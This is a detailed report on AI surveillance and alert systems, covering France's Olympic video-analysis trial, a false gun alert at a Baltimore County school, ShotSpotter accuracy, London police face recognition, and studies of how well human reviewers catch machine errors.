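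Operators can also reduce the workload by making the software less sensitive. If it flags a bag after five minutes alone instead of one, most bags whose owners have gone to buy coffee will no longer trigger an alert, but staff will hear about a dangerous one four minutes later. Similarly, a higher limit for crowd density means fewer alerts about ordinary rush hours but less warning of a crush. The French operators could immediately see that a less sensitive setting reduced alerts, but they had no way of knowing how many real incidents it made them miss or notice late, because they had hardly measured what they missed.

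### Where the software helped

The committee called the software's operational value "limited but real" ("limité mais réel"). It was most useful for detecting intrusions and people or vehicles going the wrong way, and in places with few staff. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the police used it to watch the far bank of the Marne, which was closed to the public and had few patrols. Anyone who appeared there was worth checking, so a correct alert was more likely to matter than one on a metro platform.

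SNCF had two clear successes. In one, an operator who received an alert saw someone in a closed tunnel and sent a railway security team, which issued a fine. In the other, the software detected a person on the tracks in the Eurostar area of the Gare du Nord, and national police officers caught the person further on. Neither RATP nor Cannes recorded a fine or an arrest resulting from an alert. But fines and arrests are a poor measure of a safety system, because getting someone off the tracks is a success even if nobody is punished.

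The Games were also a strange place to test the software. So many police, soldiers, private guards and volunteers were present that they would have noticed most problems without it, and the committee found it more useful at ordinary concerts and matches. Its supporters can fairly argue that the Olympic figures understate what it could do at ordinary events, but Parliament had approved it because of the exceptional risks of the Games.

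Results in Cannes improved later in 2024, when the town applied what it had learnt at the film festival to a music awards ceremony, a marathon and the Christmas market. This is the best evidence that practice and calibration matter, though it comes from one small installation.

RATP claimed that the software had halved its response time, which, if true, could matter a great deal when someone is on the tracks. But there were only 14 relevant alerts in the three categories above, so an average from the Olympics would depend on very few incidents. RATP had also planned extra staff for the Games, which alone could have shortened response times. A fairer test would compare similar incidents over the same weeks at stations with and without the software.

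Payments for the software were modest, totaling about €880,000 by early January 2025, with RATP's share at about €380,000. The total excludes the cost of the hours people spent checking the alerts.

### The civil-liberties case

Many opponents would object to the software even if it raised fewer false alarms. In 2022 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, said that software designed to detect suspicious behaviour changes both the degree and the nature of street surveillance. People who know that a program is analysing their movements may behave differently or stay away from demonstrations, and a more accurate program could strengthen that effect.

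The committee concluded that the trial, as designed and run, did not infringe public freedoms, but found that the public had been poorly informed. Critics mostly reply that the danger is what could follow the trial. Two deputies, Molac and Huwart (2025), argued in *Amendement n° CL22* that extending it would make mass surveillance seem normal and might lead to face recognition. Parliament rejected their amendment.

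The law's ban on face recognition is a safeguard, but earlier experience gives some reason to doubt that such limits hold. In December 2024 the CNIL ordered the interior ministry and six municipalities to correct breaches in their use of Briefcam, a program that analyses recorded video and falls under separate rules. Police services were not supposed to use its face recognition function, but the CNIL had learnt of one investigation in which it was used. The committee also heard that some local authorities were still using live analysis outside the trial, where it is illegal.

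Other critics object to the role of private companies. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), an opponent said that companies create the algorithms and run the systems without any real public control. That is slightly overstated, since a state laboratory tested five competing products before the purchase and the interior ministry supervised the calibration. However, the ministry did buy finished software rather than write its own.

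SNCF's report on the trespasser in the tunnel names the operator who saw the offence but doesn't mention the software. This is logical, because a person established the facts, but it means that someone who wants to contest a fine may never find out that an algorithm drew attention to them.

Interior minister Laurent Nuñez sees the software only as help for people watching a wall of screens, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. This describes fairly well what it did in 2024. The disagreement is about whether its role will stay that limited. The trial's end date keeps changing, which gives critics at least one good argument.

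### A temporary trial that now runs to 2030

The trial was supposed to end on 31 March 2025. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group, recounts that Parliament added an extension to a transport security law and that the constitutional court struck it out in April 2025 because it was unrelated to the original bill. The law on the 2030 Winter Games then extended the trial to 31 December 2027, a date more than two years before the Games begin.

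Supporters in the Assemblée nationale argued that the first timetable had been too short to judge the technology. *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (2026), from the French human rights league (LDH), complains that the authorities used the lack of convincing results as a reason to continue. A few months were indeed too short, but more time will only help if operators also start counting missed events. They could have done this in 2024 by leaving a few bags in view of the cameras for an afternoon and counting how many the software missed.

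RIPOST, a wider law on public order, extended the trial again in the summer of 2026. The government's text, *Amendement n° 907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), set the new end date at 31 December 2030, which covers the Winter Games in the Alps. The constitutional court approved nearly all of the law on 14 August.

RIPOST also allows the software to be used outside events. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), it may now watch the surroundings of places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. In May, Public Sénat described the bill as covering the inside of such buildings too. An authorisation can last three months instead of one, and the prefect can renew it for as long as the threat persists. According to Başhoruz's *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel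 du projet de loi RIPOST* (2026), the transport minister has mentioned the Gare du Nord, airports and Marseille's main station as possible sites. In early September, the interior ministry's official list of sites was still unknown.

Permanent sites would remove one of the trial's practical problems, because technicians could calibrate a camera over months instead of days and staff could learn which alerts to expect. Permanent sites would also make the software part of daily life for commuters who aren't attending any event. The government's amendment changed the year in the evaluation clause from 2027 to 2030. Parliament should therefore receive another report, but La Quadrature du Net says it is unclear whether the same committee will write it.

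The law still does not cover AI video surveillance in shops. A separate bill, which deputies debated in the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du lundi 16 février 2026* (2026), would allow a trial there until the end of 2031, solely to prevent theft. Its sponsor tried to put the same measure into RIPOST, but the joint committee of the two chambers removed it, and La Quadrature du Net reports that the bill is making little progress. Many shops already use such software, although the CNIL considers it illegal. In June 2024 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, refused to suspend the CNIL's finding against one supplier, Veesion. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026), a bill that a senator introduced in May 2026 to bring AI video surveillance into general use, went to the Senate's law committee.

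## What happens when an AI alert sends police to a person?

A false alarm about a person can end with police pointing guns at someone who has done nothing wrong, while a false alarm about smoke usually leads to a few wasted minutes at a screen or a needless trip by a fire engine. The risk depends only partly on the detector's accuracy, because police act on the message they receive, which may leave out the result of the human check.

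### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The table combines a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools with a statement from Omnilert, which supplies the gun detector.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
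| 7:04 p.m. | The software flags an object in Allen's hand. Omnilert's own monitoring team thinks it looks like a gun and forwards the image to the district |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a county police liaison examine the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal, who has not seen the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
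| 7:23 | The first patrol officer arrives |

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that several officers pointed guns at him and shouted at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed him, bent him over the bonnet of a police car and searched him. They found an empty crisp packet in his pocket.

Two groups of people checked the picture before the police came. Omnilert's team misjudged it, but the district's reviewers assessed it correctly 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The reviewers also had a short video and the camera's location, which may have helped them. However, their answer didn't reach the people who needed it.

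### A cancellation in a separate text message

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving complaints about the system. It found that 15 people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the county police, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the student's hand. The cancellation came as another text message, and the investigators concluded that someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook it. The principal noticed it only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

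The alerts were meant only to inform principals, but few people would ignore a picture of a student who may be holding a gun. The district was also unclear about what principals should do next. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by telling the school's police officer, but later said that administrators were expected to contact the central security staff directly.

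The police also missed a chance to stop the response. Their liaison had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it, so someone in the department already knew there was no gun. The precinct could have asked the liaison or the district's safety office before sending a car. Instead, the patrol officer received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, with no mention that the original alert was about an object that looked like a firearm or that it had been canceled.

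According to the local television station WMAR, the Inspector General also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. A cancellation therefore has to reach everyone who received the alert, including those it was forwarded to. The simplest fix would be to mark the page linked in the first message "cancelled", so that anyone who looks at the picture also sees the result of the check.

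Training might have helped too. The district told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. Staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had received no individual training. Training could teach them that the system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, which gives a principal good reason to wait for the safety office's answer. The figure doesn't measure how many alerts involved a real gun, though, because staff may also call the police about a convincing toy.

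The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November.

Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its Omnilert alerts only to the security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told the Banner. He said the district had had no false positives, but also described contacting parents when the system flagged children with toy weapons, so he may count a toy gun as a correct detection, or count only mistakes that reached the police. Sending alerts to fewer people would probably have prevented the Kenwood stop. But it also makes the school dependent on a small team, because a principal who never sees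 an alert can't lock the doors if that team is slow or wrongly cancels the alert.

### What did the software see?

Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colour of the packet and the way Allen held it, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. The company refused to release the picture, citing its privacy policy. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of crisps. The Inspector General concluded that the software had reacted mainly to the position and angle of his hand, which held an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond his fingers.

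If the hand was the main cause, a phone or a wallet could trigger the same alert. The district had warned people not to bring weapon lookalikes to school, but that warning doesn't help a student holding a snack. Both the company and the district said the technology had worked as intended. That fairly describes the detector, which refers doubtful objects to people, but the system was also meant to prevent a police response when an alert was cancelled.

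The Inspector General found no evidence of racial bias and noted that the software analyses moving objects without considering race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still suspects that the software performs worse on people with dark skin. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police if the boys had been white.

Software that isn't given a person's race can still make more mistakes about one racial group, for instance if dark objects stand out less against dark skin on a poor camera. To test for this, the district could film students and staff with different skin tones holding the same harmless objects, then compare how often the detector flags each group. This test wouldn't answer Davis's question about the principal, which concerns a person's judgement.

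Allen has since started therapy and avoids the benches where the police stopped him. A school district that relies on reviewers to justify a sensitive detector has to account for harm like this, and for the chance that a cancellation won't reach the people it is meant for.

### A shooting that raised no alert

Nine months before the Kenwood stop, Omnilert's software failed to detect a real gun on the cameras at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old with a pistol shot and killed a fellow student in the school's cafeteria, and then killed himself.

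The Nashville school district said the gunman and his weapon were not close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading. Omnilert said the software had not failed to recognise the gun, because the gun was not visible to the cameras. The software did correctly raise alerts on the weapons of police officers who came to help, but those alerts gave nobody useful information.

A camera system can detect a gun only if the gun is in view and large enough in the picture. Suppose a camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide and covers a 90-degree view of a room. At 10 metres, that view is 20 metres wide, so each metre takes up 96 pixels and a 20-centimetre pistol is about 19 pixels long. At 20 metres, the same pistol is fewer than 10 pixels long and a hand covers part of it, which may leave too little detail to tell it from a phone. No detection threshold would let the system find a gun behind a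 pillar or inside a bag.

Better camera positions can help reduce both false alarms and missed guns. A camera close to an entrance gives the software more pixels and the reviewer a clearer picture. But a district that buys the software because it already owns thousands of cameras has usually placed them to record fights or thefts. Before relying on the system, and after warning the police, staff could walk each route through an empty school with a replica gun and note where no alert appears.

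Even a camera with a good view may give little warning, because many attackers hide their weapon until they are ready to shoot. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers took one to two minutes to decide, which is quick for a careful check but longer than some shootings last. An alert could still help police find the gunman or let staff know to lock classroom doors.

Neither school's experience is enough to calculate an error rate. At Antioch, the system missed one gun, and the Baltimore County figures include thousands of alerts but no count of missed weapons. The Maryland Center for School Safety is conducting a two-year study of how schools can detect weapons and quickly report them to the police. The Kenwood incident is a reason for the study to also examine how quickly a school can withdraw a report.

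### How microphones locate a gunshot

Gunshot sensors cover streets where no camera has a view. The best-known system in American cities is ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, which was itself called ShotSpotter until 2023. The company puts microphones on rooftops and lamp posts and records exactly when each one picks up a loud bang.

Sound travels about 340 metres a second. If a bang reaches one microphone half a second before another, the gun was about 170 metres closer to the first. The points on a map that fit that difference form a curve. A third microphone gives another curve, and the shot came from roughly where the two cross. Echoes from tall buildings can shift the estimate by making the sound arrive late.

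Software then classifies the sound, because fireworks and backfiring engines also make sharp bangs. Company employees listen to the recording, look at the shape of the sound wave and usually decide within a minute whether to alert the police. According to the company, these reviewers overruled the software about 10% of the time, the Associated Press reported in 2023. The vendor's staff therefore verify the alert, whereas in Baltimore County the customer's staff make the final check. The police receive only the alerts the vendor has approved, and usually have no picture to check before they set out.

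### Is the alert right 9% or 97% of the time?

In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), Chicago's Inspector General examined 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, or about 97 a day. The company's reviewers had approved all of them as probable gunfire. Police records showed evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 alerts, or 9.1%. Among the 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome, the share was 10.9%. Officers documented a stop of at least one person under the same event number for 1,056 of the 50,176 alerts, or 2.1%.

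SoundThinking claims its system is 97% accurate. It replied that the Inspector General's findings did not reflect badly on the system's accuracy, and it has long argued, correctly, that officers often find nothing after real gunfire. A gunman can drive away before police arrive, a revolver leaves no spent cartridges on the ground, and officers can miss cartridges in the dark.

The 97% figure is also weak because it depends on police departments telling the company about mistakes. Suppose officers find evidence of a shooting after nine of 100 alerts, report three as errors and find nothing either way after the other 88. The share with evidence is 9%, but the company can claim 97% accuracy by counting all 88 as correct. A consulting firm hired by the company audited the figure, but an audit of customers' complaints can't reveal mistakes that no customer noticed. The real precision could be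 almost anywhere between the two numbers.

New York also had many unresolved alerts. The city's Comptroller, who audits its agencies, found in 2024 that police had responded to 940 ShotSpotter alerts in June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%) and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). Those 771 alerts can't reliably be counted as either correct or false.

Independent listeners could narrow the gap by classifying a random sample of recordings without knowing what the company or the police had decided. Field tests can help too, but they usually measure missed shots rather than false alarms. In a 2006 trial that the US National Institute of Justice funded, the system detected 233 of 234 test shots. This is good evidence that it misses few shots outdoors under similar conditions. The trial provides little evidence about false alarms, which depend on how the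 system handles fireworks, construction noise and traffic over months of normal use.

A correct alert can also lead to a death. In March 2021, Chicago police responded to a ShotSpotter alert after a man fired several shots. An officer chased 13-year-old Adam Toledo, who had been with the man, and killed him less than a second after Toledo dropped a gun and raised his hands. The Inspector General also found that some officers stopped or searched people partly because of how often there had been alerts in the area. If many of those alerts were false, people could face extra suspicion because of where the city had put its microphones.

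### Faster alerts and slower police

Supporters argue that gunshot sensors get help to victims when nobody calls 911. Carr and Doleac (2016), in *The geography, incidence, and underreporting of gun violence*, estimated that only about 12% of gunfire incidents led to a 911 call reporting shots. But they used ShotSpotter's detections to measure gunfire, so any firework the system mistook for a gun would also have counted as a shooting that residents failed to report.

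Sending officers to every alert takes time away from other work. Two officers spending 20 minutes on each of Chicago's 97 daily alerts would have taken 65 hours of police time a day. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares) compared Chicago's police districts, which got the sensors at different times. It found that after the sensors arrived, dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to urgent 911 calls, and officers reached the scene nearly two minutes later.

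Studies have mostly found that gunshot sensors do not reduce gun violence. Doucette and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of ShotSpotter Technology on Firearm Homicides and Arrests Among Large Metropolitan Counties*, examined 68 counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides. County data could miss a local effect, since the microphones may cover only a few neighbourhoods. But Eric Piza and colleagues studied the covered areas in Kansas City and Chicago and also found no reduction in gun violence, although the sensors helped police collect more ballistic evidence. An ambulance that arrives sooner could still save a wounded person even if the number of shootings stays the same, so survival needs to be studied separately.

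Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024. Police departments that still use it could treat an alert with no 911 call as less urgent than one with a caller. That would protect response times for other emergencies, but police would take longer to reach a shooting victim if nobody had called 911.

### How live face recognition picks someone out

Live face recognition starts with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, whereas gun and gunshot detectors report an object or a sound, and officers then have to work out who is involved. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment, describes how London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live face recognition. Cameras film people in a public place, and software converts each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on the watchlist. If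 the similarity score passes a threshold, the software raises an alert, and officers compare the two pictures before deciding what to do. The system deletes the biometric data of anyone it doesn't match.

The watchlist contains about 17,000 people and draws mainly on photographs taken in police custody, according to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. Near Victoria station in May 2026, the system flagged a man, and officers questioned him briefly and released him. About 30 minutes later it flagged another man, and officers handcuffed him and took him into custody.

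The software compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist, so a longer list gives it more chances to make a mistake. In a 2023 test for the Met and South Wales Police, using a threshold of 0.60, the National Physical Laboratory estimated one false alert per 60,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people and one per 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. The software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the list.

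### False alerts per face and per alert

In 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts that year. South West Londoner puts false alerts at 0.56% of all alerts, which implies about 2,140 alerts in total.

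By contrast, British Transport Police, which covers the railways, scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

| | Metropolitan Police, 2025 | British Transport Police, February to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3.5 million | 500,000 |
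| Alerts | About 2,140 | 1 |
| False alerts | 12 | 1 |
| False alerts per million faces | 3.4 | 2 |
| False alerts as a share of all alerts | 0.56% | 100% |

The railway system had a slightly lower rate of false alerts per face than the Met's, but every alert it produced was wrong. A commuter who isn't on the list can use the rate per face to judge their chance of causing a false alert. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, which also depends on how many wanted people walk past. The Met's rate per alert was about 1,600 times its rate per face because the system raised an alert for only one face in 1,600.

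At the Met's rate, half a million faces would have produced about 300 alerts. The railway police may have used a much shorter watchlist, fewer people on it may have passed through the stations, or the software may have missed some of them. The trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, and none of its alerts led to an arrest. A single false alert is too little evidence to judge the software's accuracy, but it is a reason not to promote a system using only the rate per face.

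The share of the Met's alerts that are false has fallen sharply since 2020, when it was 87.5%, according to South West Londoner. The numbers that year were small, and both the software and the choice of locations have changed since. The force may have scanned more people recently than the table shows. Biometric Update reports a police figure of 4.2 million faces and more than 1,100 arrests "last year", which probably refers to a different 12-month period from the table's.

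### Correct matches that don't end in an arrest

The Met counted more than 99% of its alerts in 2025 as correct, but fewer than half led to an arrest. Many people on the watchlist are not wanted for arrest. Officers stop some of them, such as registered sex offenders and people under court orders, to check that they are obeying their conditions. The man officers released near Victoria was on the list because of court-imposed restrictions.

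These checks sometimes uncover an offence. After an alert in Lewisham in July 2025, officers found a convicted stalker using a private browsing app that a court had forbidden. He went to prison for 20 months, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*. Most checks don't lead to prison. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, the system raised 214 alerts and contributed to 121 of the event's 636 arrests. Arab48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026) reports that police identified 86 registered sex offenders there and arrested seven of them.

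On the Paris metro, hardly any correct alerts gave staff a reason to act. London's alerts give police a reason to act much more often, mainly because the police decide in advance whom they want to find. The number of correct matches can't show whether a compliance check is a good enough reason to stop someone on the way to a carnival, because that is a question of policy.

### Eight of ten false alerts were for Black people

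The Met's published figures show ten false facial recognition alerts between September 2024 and September 2025, eight of them for Black people, according to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The officers' check prevented four needless stops. Officers questioned the other six people for less than five minutes each and arrested none of them.

The Met said that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. The sample is small, but whether the imbalance is significant depends on what the false alerts are compared with. At the 2021 census, Lewisham had the highest share of Black residents of any London borough, at about 27%. If 27% of the people who passed the cameras were Black, the chance that eight or more of ten random false alerts would be for Black people is less than one in 1,000. The result would be compatible with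 chance only if about 44% or more of the passers-by were Black. That could be true at some locations, but seems high for all of them together. The Met may have used a different comparison, such as the ethnicity of everyone the system flagged.

The software could produce such an imbalance even if it recognised Black faces as accurately as others. If Black people make up a larger share of the watchlist than of the crowd, the watchlist contains more faces that a Black passer-by could be mistaken for. This could explain some of the difference, though the burden on people who are wrongly stopped is the same whatever the cause. To separate the causes, researchers would need to know the ethnic make-up of both the crowd and the watchlist.

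The threshold for a match also affects bias in facial recognition. In its 2023 test, the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.60, but at lower thresholds the software wrongly flagged Black people significantly more often. British police had a similar problem with different software that searches stored photographs after a crime. When police chiefs raised its threshold to reduce bias, forces complained of too few leads, according to Biometric Update's *London police facial recognition expansion casts wide net*.

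### Mistaken for his brother

On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge station, the Met's system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. The brother was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Brothers often look alike, so the mistake is easy to understand.

The evidence in front of the officers made them doubt, correctly, that Thompson was the man they wanted. They had the authority to reject the software's match, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. Once they had stopped him, they expected him to prove that the software was wrong.

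Thompson later received a settlement from the Met. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, also went to court over the force's revised policy of September 2024.

### What the High Court decided

The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. The claimants accepted that the police may use live face recognition, but argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where and against whom to use it. They said this breached the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires interference with rights to have a clear basis in law. But according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows only three uses: at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be. It also sets rules for the watchlist and requires officers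 to assess whether each deployment is proportionate.

The ruling is narrower than the Met's description of it as a victory for public safety might suggest. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it broke the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups. The court considered concerns about discrimination, but the evidence before it did not persuade the court that they made the policy unlawful. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Someone the police wrongly stop could still bring a claim about that stop. Big Brother Watch has backed an attempt to appeal.

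The question of whether the cameras might deter people from protesting became more pressing in May 2026, when the Met first used the technology at a protest, during an anti-immigration march in central London. The policy requires officers to consider this effect, and the court treated that requirement as a real safeguard. But the police's figures don't include people who stay at home, so the Met would have to survey potential protesters to find out how many the cameras had deterred.

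In the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the government agrees that the police can already use face recognition lawfully, but it wants a specific law before they use it much more widely. The government has since announced plans for such a law and for an independent body that could pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Police forces would also have to show independent test results on bias by age, sex and race.

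Some of the remaining problems can be fixed without a new law. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gave the Met's live face recognition a "reasonable" rating for data protection, but found that the force did not refresh officers' training or officially record who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. Investigators in Maryland had found a similar gap when they asked for Baltimore County's attendance logs.

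## Do the people who check alerts catch the machine's mistakes?

People who check alerts catch many of the machine's mistakes, but often fewer than the rules for human oversight assume. The reviewers in Baltimore County saw within two minutes that the student at Kenwood High School had no gun. Yet Australian passport staff gave the wrong answer about half the time when researchers tested them on the face recognition output they check every day. Checking fails when attention fades during a long watch, or when people follow wrong advice, stop looking closely at a system that is usually right, or respond slowly after many false alarms.

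### Long watches

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals during long watches. In his test, people watched a plain dial whose pointer moved one step a second. About 12 times in half an hour, the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. In a two-hour session, air force cadets missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

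Software can take over the tiring job of watching cameras, which is a good reason to use it, but checking its alerts is tiring too. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) cites experiments in which people comparing pairs of faces became considerably worse at noticing mismatches over one long session. These people always had something to judge, so a steady supply of alerts won't necessarily keep a reviewer attentive.

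### Following the machine, or not looking at all

Automation bias is following a machine despite contrary evidence, as when a reviewer approves an obvious false alarm. *Complacency* is checking a usually reliable system too little, as when a guard stops glancing at the other screens because the detector is silent. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice, which triggers it, and complacency to missing advice, which exposes it.

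In a simple flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was occasionally wrong. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When it wrongly told them to act, they did so about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed that the aid was wrong.

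Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers two manual tasks while an automatic system monitored a set of engine gauges for faults. The volunteers noticed about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges noticed nearly all of these faults. Complacency therefore seems to depend on how people divide their attention, so a dispatcher who also answers the phone is more at risk than one who only checks alerts.

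Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because a dispatcher who searched every camera without an alert for missed smoke would save no time by using a detector. But people rarely know how often the system misses something, so they can't tell how much checking is enough. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

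### What false alarms do to a busy person

The *cry-wolf effect* is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many false alarms. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether false alarms or missed events do more damage. Thirty-two students steered a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when they noticed.

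One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. In a third group the aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. In the last group it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. In the table, a higher sensitivity (d′) means the students were better at telling failures from normal readings.

| Aid | Sensitivity (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
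| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| 32 missed failures | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

The students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse than those with no aid, even though an alarm sounded for every failure. They seem to have double-checked the gauge each time, yet they still accepted 35% of the false alarms and failed to act on 7% of the correct ones. The students whose aid missed failures acted on every alarm.

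The false alarms hurt the students' performance even when the aid was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. They still steered worse than the students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues think people may notice false alarms more than misses and come to distrust the aid in general.

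This experiment had only eight students in each group, and the difference in steering between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives other reasons for caution. Most such experiments used difficult detection tasks, and one that compared misses and false alarms that were both easy to notice found that they had similar effects on trust. The two errors also differ in their consequences, because a false alarm may only delay a train, while a missed person on the track could die.

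The result changes how to estimate the harm of a false alarm, though it does not mean that false alarms are always the worse error. An engineer applying the threshold rule from signal detection theory might count a false alarm as two minutes of lost staff time. If each one also makes the response to the next real fire a little slower or less certain, that estimate is too low, and the resulting threshold will be too low as well.

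### How reliable must an aid be?

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled results from 20 studies and estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. The figure doesn't transfer easily to alert systems, so it is hard to use as a minimum standard for them.

One problem is that it treats both kinds of error alike. Both faulty aids in the gauge experiment were right in 48 of 80 trials (60%), yet one harmed performance on the monitoring task much more. Another problem is that events are more common in laboratory experiments than in wildfire detection. The detector in the invented wildfire network is right about 99.99% of images but only 6% of its alerts, and neither figure predicts whether the detector helps.

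The comparison with an unaided person also doesn't hold for large camera networks, because nobody can watch 1,000 cameras without help the way a student can watch one gauge. Even if only 6% of a detector's alerts are real fires, it may find fires that no one would have seen, as long as the people checking its alerts can keep up.

### People who check faces

Face recognition offers some of the best evidence on how well people check a machine's output, because researchers know whether two photographs show the same person. The Australian Passport Office uses face recognition to find people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software returns the most similar faces in the database, and a staff member decides whether any of them is the applicant.

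In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested whether people could spot an applicant in lists of eight faces. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. With up to 18 seconds per list, 24 passport staff were right 48.1% of the time. A group of 48 untrained students and members of the public scored 47.6%. Someone who answered "not here" every time would have scored 50% but never caught a fraud. Seven specialist facial examiners scored 69.1%.

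The ordinary staff had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, and staff who used the software checked about 60 lists a day. Their scores were unrelated to length of service. An earlier paper, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), found a similar result when passport officers compared live people with ID photographs. The officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs and were no more accurate than students.

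The software makes the task harder because it searches more than a million passports, so the wrong faces it finds look more like the applicant than the faces a researcher could pick by hand from a small collection. The task may be even harder in real work, because people tend to overlook mismatches when they are rare, and by one estimate only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. Someone checking wildfire alerts has a similar problem if nearly all the alerts are false.

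### How the machine's answer shifts a judgement

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how seeing an answer first affects the answers people give. They showed 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, supposedly from a computer or another person, that marked the pair as the same person or different people. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

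| Label shown | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before calling two faces the same, but did not measurably reduce their ability to tell faces apart. In detector terms, the labels moved the volunteers' threshold but not their ROC curve. Labels attributed to a computer had the same effect as labels attributed to a person, although the volunteers had said they distrusted other people more.

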